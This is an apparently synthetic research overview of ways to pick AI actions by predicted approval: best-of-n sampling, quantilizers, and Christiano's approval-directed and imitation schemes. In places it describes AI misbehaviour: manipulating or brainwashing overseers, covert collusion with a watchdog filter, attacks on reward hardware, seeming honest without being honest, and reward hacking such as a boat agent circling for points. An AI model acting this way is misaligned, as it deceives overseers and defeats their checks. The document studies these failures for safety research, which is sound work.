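# Best-of-n sampling, quantilizers and other ways to select human-like AI proposals by predicted approval

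## Imitation, approval and the ways of choosing among proposals

An AI system that acts for someone needs a way to choose what to do next, such as which reply to send or where to move a robot arm. One well-studied method is imitation, in which the system does what a person would do in its place. Another is approval, in which the system compares possible actions and takes the one that an overseer (the person or group whose judgement counts) would rate highest. Several designs since the mid-2010s combine the two. A model that imitates people proposes a number of actions, and the system uses a prediction of the overseer's approval to choose among them. These designs are meant to keep most of imitation's safety and gain some of approval's capability.

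The case for imitation is that people rarely do anything catastrophic in ordinary work, so a faithful copy rarely will either. In Arbital's *Imitation and justification*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote much of the early work on both procedures, says imitation carries a minimal risk of "perverse instantiation", which means satisfying the letter of a request in a way that nobody wanted. He worries that copying a human may be harder than solving the problem at hand. A robot with clumsier hands than its teacher's may drop everything it carries if it copies the teacher's speed. It could manage by going slowly, but the teacher never demonstrated that. Even a perfect copy is no more capable than the person it copies.

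Selecting actions by approval removes the need to copy anyone. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano has the system estimate the rating its overseer would give each action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer only has to judge, and can (at least hypothetically) spend far longer judging an action than anyone could spend choosing one while acting. Christiano also expects the scheme to fail gracefully, because an apathetic overseer who rates superficially gets a lackadaisical system, whereas a badly specified goal might produce one that works against its users. The scheme is limited to actions that look good to both the system and the overseer. A further worry, important for the rest of this report, is that the overseer may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and a system that searches for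 the highest rating may find those actions.

Imitation and approval-seeking have different weaknesses, which is the reason to combine them. Christiano points out in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that practical systems will probably be very strong in some respects and subhuman in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them. Pure imitation would then fail, and pure approval-seeking would be dangerous.

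### Base policy, score and selection rule

A hybrid of this sort has three parts. The base policy, or base distribution, produces the proposals and is either a model trained to imitate people or, in some versions, the people themselves. The score is a number used to rank the proposals, usually a model's prediction of the overseer's approval. The selection rule determines which action to take from the ranked proposals. A proposal also has a true value, which is how good it really is, and much of the trouble with these designs arises because the score can differ from the true value.

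Language-model developers now routinely build the first two parts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fine-tune a model on human-written answers to get an imitator. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. Developers ask for comparisons because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, which is also why approval is attractive.

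To illustrate the selection rules, suppose a shop has trained a model on its staff's past replies to customers, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. To keep the arithmetic exact, assume the model can produce only ten replies, each with probability one tenth. A reward model predicts how the shop's manager would rate each reply from 0 to 100, giving scores of 31, 38, 44, 52, 57, 63, 68, 74, 81 and 93. The reply that scores 81 apologises and offers a replacement by Friday. The reply that scores 93 is warmer and promises a cash refund within the hour, which the manager would have liked on a quick reading but the shop cannot pay.

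Best-of-n draws n proposals from the base policy and picks the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the shop's system draws four drafts, possibly with repeats, and sends the highest-scoring one. It sends the refund promise whenever that reply is among the four drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. It sends the offer of a replacement 25% of the time. It sends the lowest-scoring of the ten replies only if all four draws produce it, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

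Threshold acceptance draws proposals until one scores above a fixed threshold, and selects it. With the threshold at 70, three replies qualify, and the system sends each a third of the time and needs 3.3 draws on average. Raising the threshold to 90 leaves only the refund promise and increases the average to ten draws.

The q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximize a utility function. With q = 0.3, the shop's quantilizer is equally likely to choose the replies scored 74, 81 and 93. With q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer. Nobody can list every reply a real language model could give,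 so in practice a quantilizer has to draw a large sample, rank it, and pick at random from the top fraction.

In the shop, the 0.3-quantilizer and the threshold of 70 give the same result, but they behave differently when the next customer writes. A quantilizer fixes the fraction of proposals it chooses from, whatever their scores, and best-of-n fixes the number of draws. A threshold fixes the minimum score and lets the amount of searching vary. If the next question is hard and only one draft in 5,000 meets the threshold, the system will search through about 5,000 drafts to find it, and the rule includes no warning that the system is now choosing among very unusual proposals.

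Thresholds are also harder to use with reward models trained on comparisons. In the standard statistical model that Liu and colleagues describe, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Each comparison is between answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all the scores for that question changes no prediction. The data don't determine that constant, and it can differ from one question to the next. This doesn't affect best-of-n or the quantilizer, which need only the ranking within a question, but a team that wants one threshold for all questions has to calibrate the scores some other way.

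In statistics, "rejection sampling" means drawing from a target distribution p by using a proposal distribution q that is easier to sample. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) describes the procedure, which requires a number M that the ratio p/q never exceeds. One draws from q, accepts the draw with probability p/(Mq), and otherwise starts again. Threshold acceptance is the special case in which the target is the base policy conditioned on the score clearing a threshold, so a draw is accepted exactly when its score does so. Language-model papers often use the same term for best-of-n, which causes confusion because best-of-n always stops after n draws, even if the best of them is poor.

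### How far selection can move the base distribution

Selection pressure is how strongly a rule favours high scores. It increases with n in best-of-n sampling and with 1/q in quantilizers, but comparing different rules requires a common measure, and two are in use. The likelihood-ratio cap is the largest factor by which selection can raise any action's probability above its base probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability after selection and its base probability, taken over actions drawn from the selected distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

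For best-of-n, the cap is n. Best-of-n can output any action with base probability p only if that action appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, here np. So the action becomes at most n times as probable as before. In the shop example, best-of-4 raised the probability of the refund promise from 10% to 34%, a factor of 3.4.

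The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the cap holds even if the reward model is badly wrong or an adversary wrote it. The cap also applies to whole classes of action. If one in 10,000 drafts from the base policy would do serious damage, best-of-16 sends a damaging draft at most 16 times in 10,000. For the quantilizer, the cap is a factor of 1/q, which also gives a bound on its expected harm. For threshold acceptance, it is 1/w, where w is the share of base proposals that pass the threshold.

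It matters what counts as a single selection, though, because the effects of repeated selections multiply. An agent that applies best-of-16 at each of five successive steps can make some five-step course of action up to 16^5 (about a million) times as likely.

When scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, one can work out the whole selected distribution. Let F be the share of base proposals that score lower than a given proposal. For a random draw from the base policy, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has F below some value v only if all n draws do, which has probability v^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's F, which is n·v^(n−1). So selection multiplies the base density of each proposal by

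n·F^(n−1).

With n = 16, a proposal at the top becomes 16 times as probable, one near the 83rd percentile stays about as probable as before, and one at the median becomes 2,048 times less probable. Best-of-n thus raises the probability of top proposals only modestly, within the cap, but drastically lowers that of the ordinary proposals that make up most of what the imitator would have done.

The KL divergence is the average of log(n·F^(n−1)) over the winners, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log F. Integrating log v against the density n·v^(n−1) gives −1/n for that last average, so

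KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The table compares this with the exact value for the shop's ten replies and with the KL divergence of a quantilizer with the same cap. The quantilizer's divergence is log n because it makes every proposal it keeps exactly n times as probable.

| n (also the cap) | Average share of base proposals that the winner beats | KL of best-of-n, continuous scores (nats) | KL of best-of-n, ten replies (nats) | KL of a quantilizer with q = 1/n, continuous scores (nats) |
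|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.73 | 2.77 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 2.30 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 2.30 | 6.91 |

KL grows only logarithmically with the number of drafts, n, so once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.7 nats. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers from language models, criticizes the whole approach for adding little optimization for the computation it uses, and suggests that a developer might do better by training a bigger model for longer.

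The fourth column stops rising because the shop's model has only ten replies. Once the system has found the top one, further draws find it again. Many papers had nevertheless treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as exact for any language model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is generally only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when each possible output is so unlikely that n draws will rarely repeat one, as with long free-form text. It is less accurate for questions with an obvious answer. With the Gemma 9B language model and the question "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already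 loose at around 20 samples.

The error is on the safe side, because graphs drawn with the formula overstate how far best-of-n has drifted from its base. But a small KL divergence is less reassuring than a cap, because it is an average. Suppose one draft in a million is disastrous and happens to get the top score. Best-of-1,000 will send it about once in a thousand times, and that thousandfold increase accounts for less than 0.01 of the 5.91 nats. The cap is therefore the better guide to the risk of rare disasters, while KL is more informative about the general drift away from human behaviour.

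The choice of measure also changes which rule looks best. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with threshold acceptance, which they call "rewind-and-repeat", by win rate, the chance that the selected output outscores a fresh draw from the base policy. Best-of-n had the higher win rate for a given KL divergence, while threshold acceptance did better for a given amount of computing. With continuous scores and a cap of 10, best-of-10 has a win rate of 91% at 1.40 nats. Accepting the first draft that scores in the top tenth of the base policy's distribution gives 95% at 2.30 nats and takes ten draws on average. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same output distribution. So a designer who wants the highest scores a fixed cap allows should prefer the quantilizer, and one who wants to stay close to the base policy on average should prefer best-of-n.

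All of these win rates measure the score. The effect on true value depends on where the score is wrong. In the shop example, the average score rises from 60 with a single draw to 80 with n = 4 and 91 with n = 16. The reply the shop should want to send, the offer of a replacement, goes out 10% of the time with one draw and peaks at 27% with n = 6. By n = 16 it has fallen to 16%, and the refund promise goes out 81% of the time. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls.

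This example is contrived so that a bad reply ranks highest. A real base policy might never produce such a reply, or a better reward model might rank it near the bottom, and then drawing more drafts would improve the results. With n = 1 or q = 1, the system only imitates people and is about as safe and capable as they are. Each of the following designs selects more strongly than that, and the question for each is how safety and capability change as n or 1/q grows.

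## Christiano's early proposals for combining mimicry with approval

In 2014 Christiano described the pure approval scheme in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An AI system called Arthur takes whichever action it expects its human overseer, Hugh, to rate highest. In the easiest case, Arthur can assign a probability to any sentence in plain English, and it estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur has a score and a selection rule but no base policy. It considers actions whether or not any person would have thought of them, so only its ability to search limits the selection pressure.

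An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker one limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh wouldn't understand even after hours of study, Arthur predicts a mediocre rating and plays something else. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. The rating is hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and billions of well-judged small decisions could add up to much better chess than his own. An early Arthur can also help Hugh oversee a stronger successor, which Christiano calls bootstrapping.

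Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano would have Hugh reward caution when Arthur doesn't know the bridge is safe, and penalize a needless stop only slightly. If Hugh gives 0.995 to a needless stop and 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, Arthur stops.

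### Why a clumsy imitator copies the failures

Imitation would avoid the open-ended search for high ratings, but it works badly when the imitator can't do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

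The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that stacks slowly never matches the person, while one that always fails matches 5% of the time. The KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person has zero probability of doing so. If the robot always fails, the divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. An observer who sees one trial by each and has to say which is the robot's will always identify a slow stacker. If the robot always fails, the observer is right 97.5% of the time, because in one round in twenty both piles fall and the observer has to guess. In another version of the example, the person fails only 1% of the time, and constant failure is still the closest match.

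This is a problem for the safety argument as well as for usefulness. A copycat was attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but an imitator that can only approximate its teacher can't guarantee that. Christiano adds that the guarantee would be undesirable here, because the robot should stack slowly, which the person never does.

Christiano concedes that the obvious fix is to return to maximization. A developer could infer the goal behind the person's behaviour and have the robot pursue it, or have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and have the robot maximize that score. He calls this a sensible response and the only one researchers really understood at the time. But the second option is close to approval-direction and brings back the worry about actions that get high ratings for bad reasons. He therefore thought it worth trying to fix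 imitation directly.

### Meeting halfway

His fix was to change what the person demonstrates. It builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples, a second tries to tell them from real data, and each improves by training against the other. The real data in that framework are fixed, but in *Reward engineering* Christiano proposes that the human operator perform the task in a way optimized to fool the second network.

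Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* adds a third character, an AI evaluator called Eva. In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva looks at the two outputs and guesses which is whose. If Eva guesses correctly, it gets a payoff of 1 and Arthur gets −1. If Eva is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. Arthur doesn't need to know anything about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always accomplish the task, and within that constraint he tries to pass for Arthur.

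The block-stacking example shows why Hugh disguises himself. If Hugh stacks normally, Arthur earns an average of −0.95 a round by always failing and −1 by stacking slowly, so training favours failure. Hugh then notices that Eva recognizes him by his speed, and he slows down. Once he reliably takes 10 seconds, Arthur can match him by stacking slowly, and Eva can do no better than guess. Arthur's average payoff for slow stacking rises to 0, while always failing now earns −1. Training then favours the behaviour everyone wanted, even though nobody has written down a measure of success.

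Christiano claims that this procedure can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. The intersection depends on their methods as well as what they can achieve, so if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection cannot move at all. In the exact definition, Eva divides all the methods of achieving a task into a set H that it attributes to Hugh and a set A that it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can achieve the task if Eva cannot learn any division in which Hugh cannot succeed by any method in A and Arthur cannot succeed by any method in H.

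Such a division is easy to find for walking and crawling, and the game gets stuck there. No such division exists for the blocks, because both players can stack slowly. If Eva puts slow stacking in A, Hugh can switch to it, and if she puts it in H, Arthur can.

The argument that training succeeds whenever the intersection can do the task starts by supposing that Arthur never learns it. Hugh always achieves it, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell the two players apart. If neither player can prevent this by changing his method, Eva has found a division of the kind just described, and the task was outside the intersection. The argument also assumes that the players keep adjusting until one of them can't improve any further, which adversarial training doesn't always achieve. Christiano notes that in experiments with these networks the two sides had to stay roughly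 equal in strength.

The assumption about Eva is also demanding. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is asked for an original picture and alters an existing one instead. Arthur needs to have seen only that one picture, but Eva might have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. If she misses it, Arthur can win the game without doing the task.

### Training against a judge

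These schemes use the judge at a different stage from best-of-n, which ranks finished proposals and leaves the model unchanged. In meeting halfway, Arthur produces one action, which the system normally takes, and Eva's judgements are used to train Arthur. Eva judges how closely Arthur resembles Hugh rather than whether Hugh would approve, and Hugh's preferences enter only through what he chooses to demonstrate. There is also no cap on the likelihood ratio, since training against Eva can make Arthur always take an action it almost never took before.

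Humans could play their part in the game only rarely once the system is in use. The system usually just carries out Arthur's action, x. Occasionally, at random or because an adversarial system flags a possible mistake, it pauses before acting. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing x, questions Eva about how it will judge, and produces an alternative, x′, that reflects what he wants and that Eva might take for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's. Arthur chooses every action as though it will be reviewed this way.

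Christiano mentions filtering in one parenthesis, as additional reassurance against catastrophe. The system could also reject any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize catastrophic consequences, it will attribute such an action to Arthur. If the system drew again after each rejection, this would be threshold acceptance with human-likeness as the score, but Christiano doesn't say what should follow a rejection. The filter would also do little once training had fully succeeded, because Eva could no longer tell Arthur from Hugh. It would be most useful in situations that training had not prepared Arthur for.

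Arbital's *Imitation and justification* proposes that people demonstrate their reasons as well as their actions, which gives the judge more information. A person teaching a system to play Go explains each move, for instance by pointing out which groups of stones are dead, and the system learns to produce moves with explanations. It discards the explanations when it plays. Explanations should speed up learning, because they mention structure that the moves alone might rarely reveal. They should also help an evaluator like Eva, which can give a low score to a complicated action that serves none of the goals a person would claim to have.

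A longer version of the scheme has two AI players, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an action and justifies it, Bob criticizes the justification, and they argue. A human sometimes takes one of the roles, and an evaluator reads the transcript and guesses which player, if any, was human. The argument has no formal winner, but if humans usually win in practice, the evaluator will learn to treat winning as a sign of being human, and the AI players will then try to win. In normal operation the system stops as soon as Alice proposes an action, so Bob is used only in training, although he might have made a useful filter.

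In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano tries to specify an approval scheme that a programmer could write, and the result is closer to filtering. One learner, A, proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. In the remaining 1%, a second learner, B, may challenge the proposal. If B does, a human operator judges the proposal and the challenge, giving A and B each a payoff of 1 or −1, and A must propose a new action. The operator can call on AI assistants that work in the same way, except that B can challenge everything they do. A challenge blocks an action and makes the system draw again, but ordinary actions are rarely open to challenge.

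An earlier version also had a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent algorithm that would filter the outputs of A and B whenever the operator consulted them. Christiano withdrew it after realizing that A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing about what got through.

### Whether people can make themselves imitable

Meeting halfway depends on Hugh finding a way to do the task that Arthur can copy. That may be harder than the task itself, because Hugh has to understand Arthur's limitations and work within them. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI player can't learn to do the same. Eva may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI player trained to satisfy that rule will chase stars it can't catch and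 may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Hugh responds by giving up stars so that Eva learns a new rule, and the process repeats.

This is easy when Eva's rule is a weighted sum of a few features, since Hugh may be able to read the weights. In harder cases, Hugh and the AI may move through the game quite differently, and Hugh may be unable to move like a machine. Christiano suggests letting Hugh direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", or having a program search for a path near Hugh's own that fools Eva. For a task like writing an explanatory document, Hugh would also need to understand why Eva classifies a passage as human. For this, Christiano proposes detailed feedback, a transparent model or explanations from Eva, each of which is a research problem in its own right.

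Christiano says the key problem with mimicry is that imitation is difficult. He expects the difficulty to stay about the same as AI systems improve, and notes that researchers already choose tasks and demonstrations that their systems can manage. I don't think the blocks example gives further reason for that optimism, because the shared method there was obvious.

Christiano also acknowledges that the intersection may be significantly weaker than either Hugh or Arthur, so the system may initially be less capable than an ordinary approval-directed agent. He relies on bootstrapping to make up the difference, with AI systems helping Hugh give better demonstrations, but says he is less certain that this will work here than with approval-directed agents.

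### The stand-in for the overseer and the limits of its knowledge

Two problems with approval-direction remain even if the imitation half works. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) asked how anyone could trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how a system that seeks approval for individual actions could compete with one that plans ahead. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of hypothetical brain-like AI, takes up both questions in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), but gives the second a different emphasis. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's later bootstrapping programme, which Byrnes doesn't think would work very well.

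Byrnes first explains why approval-direction discourages manipulation. A system that maximizes its overseer's future approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. If the present overseer judges the plan instead, he will give a plan to brainwash him a low rating. But no person could judge every plan. Even a human going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, and Byrnes estimates that useful AI work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the first problem is that the substitute's judgements may diverge from his.

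Christiano's main reply is to keep involving the real overseer. In the scheme with A and B, operators review a small share of actions and the learner trains on their scores, which can expose errors in its predictions. The challenger looks for bad proposals, and the AI assistants help the operator see their flaws. This works only for mistakes that people can survive and correct. Christiano distinguishes an attempt to deceive the operator, which B might rebut, from a threat to the operator or an attack on the hardware that records the score, which might prevent B from being heard. In *Abstract approval-direction* he grants that even showing an action to a person could be dangerous if the system had optimized it to distort the person's judgement. He suggests replacing approval with mimicry as one defence.

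Another defence is to apply approval to the agent's internal steps. If an agent chose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, it would have no reason to search for flaws in his ratings, since he would disapprove of the search. But Hugh, or a model of him, would then have to rate those steps correctly, which moves some of the difficulty inside the agent. Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

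Byrnes is unconvinced by the replies that rely on Christiano's bootstrapping and looks for another in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking he is honest too, even if he is sure the trick would work, because the friend he imagines disapproves of the plan now. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a mind can contain a judge of the right kind. Asked whether it solves the two problems, he answers, "I don't know!" One commenter objected that nothing would correct the imagined friend's opinions if they drifted from what is actually good.

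By July 2026, Byrnes had described this difficulty more precisely in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If developers keep updating the learned judge on new labels, the system will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer reflect what the developers intended. If they stop updating it, the system's understanding of the world will change until the old labels lose their meaning. He finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, but leans towards continued updating. He also suspects that a system rewarded with a particular person's approval would learn to seem honest before learning to be honest, because the person expressed approval in every rewarded case.

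The harm from a faulty stand-in depends on how hard the system searches for actions that the stand-in rates highly. The quantilizer, described in the next section, limits that search.

The second problem Byrnes raises is that the substitute can approve only what the overseer could understand. In his example, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A model of today's overseer cannot rate the idea, because today's overseer doesn't know what it means. Weaker selection doesn't help, because the judge may give a low score to a good proposal it can't follow, however many drafts the system draws.

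Christiano answers in *Abstract approval-direction* that the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and at least as much time to think as the AI had. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the related suggestion of rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human can follow. The AI must have built any new concept out of other concepts, some of which may be familiar to the human.

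Both answers require the AI to explain itself nearly as well as it acts. Christiano acknowledged that many systems could not do this at all, such as a drone controller that flies well but can't explain to a human operator why a particular motor command was right. If the overseer's ratings are used as training data, the overseer and his assistants must also actually do the thinking, with perhaps a week per action instead of an imagined eternity. Christiano left open whether that would be enough for the overseer to judge the AI's proposals.

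## The quantilizer and its bound on harm

Jessica Taylor wrote *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* in 2015, and it appeared the next year at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. The paper concerns systems whose goal leaves out something their operators care about. Its example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't cover market crashes. Taylor's quantilizer leaves the goal as it is and limits how far the agent can stray from a base distribution that the operators already trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

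Let p(a) be the base probability of action a. Starting from the top of the ranking, the q-quantilizer gives each action probability p(a)/q until the total reaches 1. An action at the boundary gets whatever probability is left. If several actions tie there, they share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) handles ties the same way in its closed-form definition. With q = 0.25, the shop's quantilizer sends the replies scored 93 and 81 with probability 40% each and the reply scored 74 with probability 20%. Taylor ranks actions by expected utility, while the designs covered here rank them by predicted approval.

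### Why the expected cost grows by at most 1/q

Suppose each action has a cost c(a), which is zero or positive and which the score ignores. It could be the amount by which the action leaves things worse than doing nothing would have. The designer doesn't know this cost and never has to write it down. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. By construction, Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q, so

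expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base.

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm on average as its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. A quantilizer reaches this limit only if all the harm comes from the actions it keeps. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer is on average exactly as harmful as the base distribution.

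The same calculation works for best-of-n, whose likelihood-ratio cap is n, so its expected cost is at most n times that of the base.

If a disastrous action has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster, so the bound applies to that probability. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is then up to 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for the base policy. To keep the total risk over those decisions below 1%, an operator would need q to be at least 0.1.

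The proof fails if costs can be negative, because the quantilizer might then discard benefits that had been offsetting the harms. Suppose one in a hundred of a person's actions does 100 units of good that nobody measures, and another one in a hundred does 100 units of harm. On average the two cancel. If the score ranks the harmful actions highest, a 0.01-quantilizer might choose only those and do 100 units of harm every time. The theorem still holds for the harm alone, which has risen from an average of 1 unit to 100, but the base policy was acceptable only because it also did good. Taylor worried that much ordinary behaviour is like this, since small actions can have large consequences far in the future. MIRI listed this problem among the weaknesses of quantilizers when it announced the paper.

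### Why no other rule gives a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among selection rules that guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, assuming the designer knows only that the expected cost under the base is at most k. In the worst case for any rule, all the cost falls on the action whose probability the rule has multiplied by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the expected cost is t·k. A rule that meets the guarantee therefore can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

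A selection rule gets the highest expected score within that limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The q-quantilizer does this, which is why it had a higher win rate than best-of-n with the same limit.

Many rules that seem cautious have no useful guarantee of this kind. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post that restates Taylor's theorems, gives the example of an agent that takes the single action with the best combination of score and human-likeness. If a person would take that action once in a million times, the agent has made it a million times as likely, and all the unknown harm might come from that action. Penalizing unusual actions makes such a choice less likely but doesn't limit how much the agent can multiply an action's probability. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*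 considers the optimality theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because language-model developers already penalize departures from a base model when they train on human preferences.

The theorem also explains why quantilizers keep the very top of the ranking, where the score seems most likely to be wrong. Under Taylor's assumption, the harm could be anywhere in the ranking, so moving the selection from the top 1% to the next 1% lowers the expected score without improving the guarantee. Designers who know more could do better. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a forum discussion, notes that discarding the top can be optimal if the score's accuracy deteriorates fast enough there.

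### Repeated decisions

The calculation for 1,000 decisions assumed that each disaster comes from one bad action, but some disasters take a series of actions that are each harmless on their own. Suppose a disastrous plan has three steps, and a person who has taken the earlier steps takes the next with probability one in a thousand. The base probability of the whole plan is then one in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses each step separately can raise the probability of each step to one in ten, which raises the probability of the plan to one in a thousand, a millionfold increase. If it instead ranks complete three-step plans and chooses among the top 1%, the plan's probability can't exceed one in ten million.

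Taylor illustrates the difference with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The base distribution is uniform and q is one eighth. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs have a probability of 1/64 under the base distribution, so their expected cost could grow by a factor of 64. An agent that quantilizes both games together chooses uniformly among pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and its expected cost can grow by a factor of at most 8. The average total is 1.67 for this agent, 1.875 for the one that quantilizes separately, and 1 for the base distribution.

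Most of that gap comes from the difference in selection pressure. A quantilizer over pairs with a cap of 64 would average 1.88, hardly better than choosing separately. Stepwise selection is dangerous because it takes so few draws to reach a high cap. Drawing 100 proposals at each of three steps takes 300 draws and can multiply a plan's probability by up to a million, whereas a system that drew whole plans would need about a million draws to select that hard.

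Taylor considered assuming that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each decision, in which case the bound of 1/q also applies to the total, however many decisions there are. But she gave an example where this assumption fails badly. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades encode a hostile AI, each trade was still at most twice as likely as under the base. The additive assumption therefore implies that the sequence was at most twice as costly, even though its probability under the base was 2^−1,000,000. Taylor adds that quantilizing each decision independently wouldn't produce this outcome, and she thought it usually safe, but she had no assumption about costs that would permit it and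 still rule out the trading AI.

Vanessa Kosoy developed the additive approach for agents whose actions affect what happens next. She used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and its action in each state determines the odds of the next one. The agent knows the reward in every state. There is also an unknown penalty for being in each state, and the agent knows only that a reference policy, such as a person's behaviour, incurs a limited amount of it on average. Kosoy showed that the policy with the best guaranteed result maximizes

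expected reward − η × (largest ratio of time shares).

The ratio is the share of time the agent spends in a state divided by the share the reference policy spends there, with later times given less weight. The penalty depends on the state where this ratio is largest, and η sets the penalty's weight. If a human operator spends 0.1% of the time logged in as a system administrator, an agent whose ratio is capped at 10 can spend at most 1% of its time that way, however many steps it takes to get there.

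Such a policy usually has to randomize its actions, unlike an ordinary optimal policy, but it never needs to remember how it reached a state. Kosoy also found an algorithm that computes it in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting isn't fundamentally harder than optimizing. The guarantee covers only harms that belong to individual states. It would cover the stock trader if the state included the file of past trades, but there would then be 2^1,000,000 possible files to track.

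In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see a false reward in some states. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which earned it a high observed reward while it lost every race. They proved that an agent that maximizes observed reward can end up with almost the worst possible true reward, even in easy environments. A Bayesian agent that tries to allow for the corruption can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

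Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random among those with an observed reward above a bar, and stays there. Because it makes one random choice for the whole future, its risk doesn't multiply with every step. The bar is a fixed reward, so in this report's terms the agent uses threshold acceptance with a uniform base over states. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If at most a share r of the states are corrupt, and good states are plentiful enough, the best bar is 1 − √r, and the agent's average shortfall from the ideal is at most

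1 − (1 − √r)².

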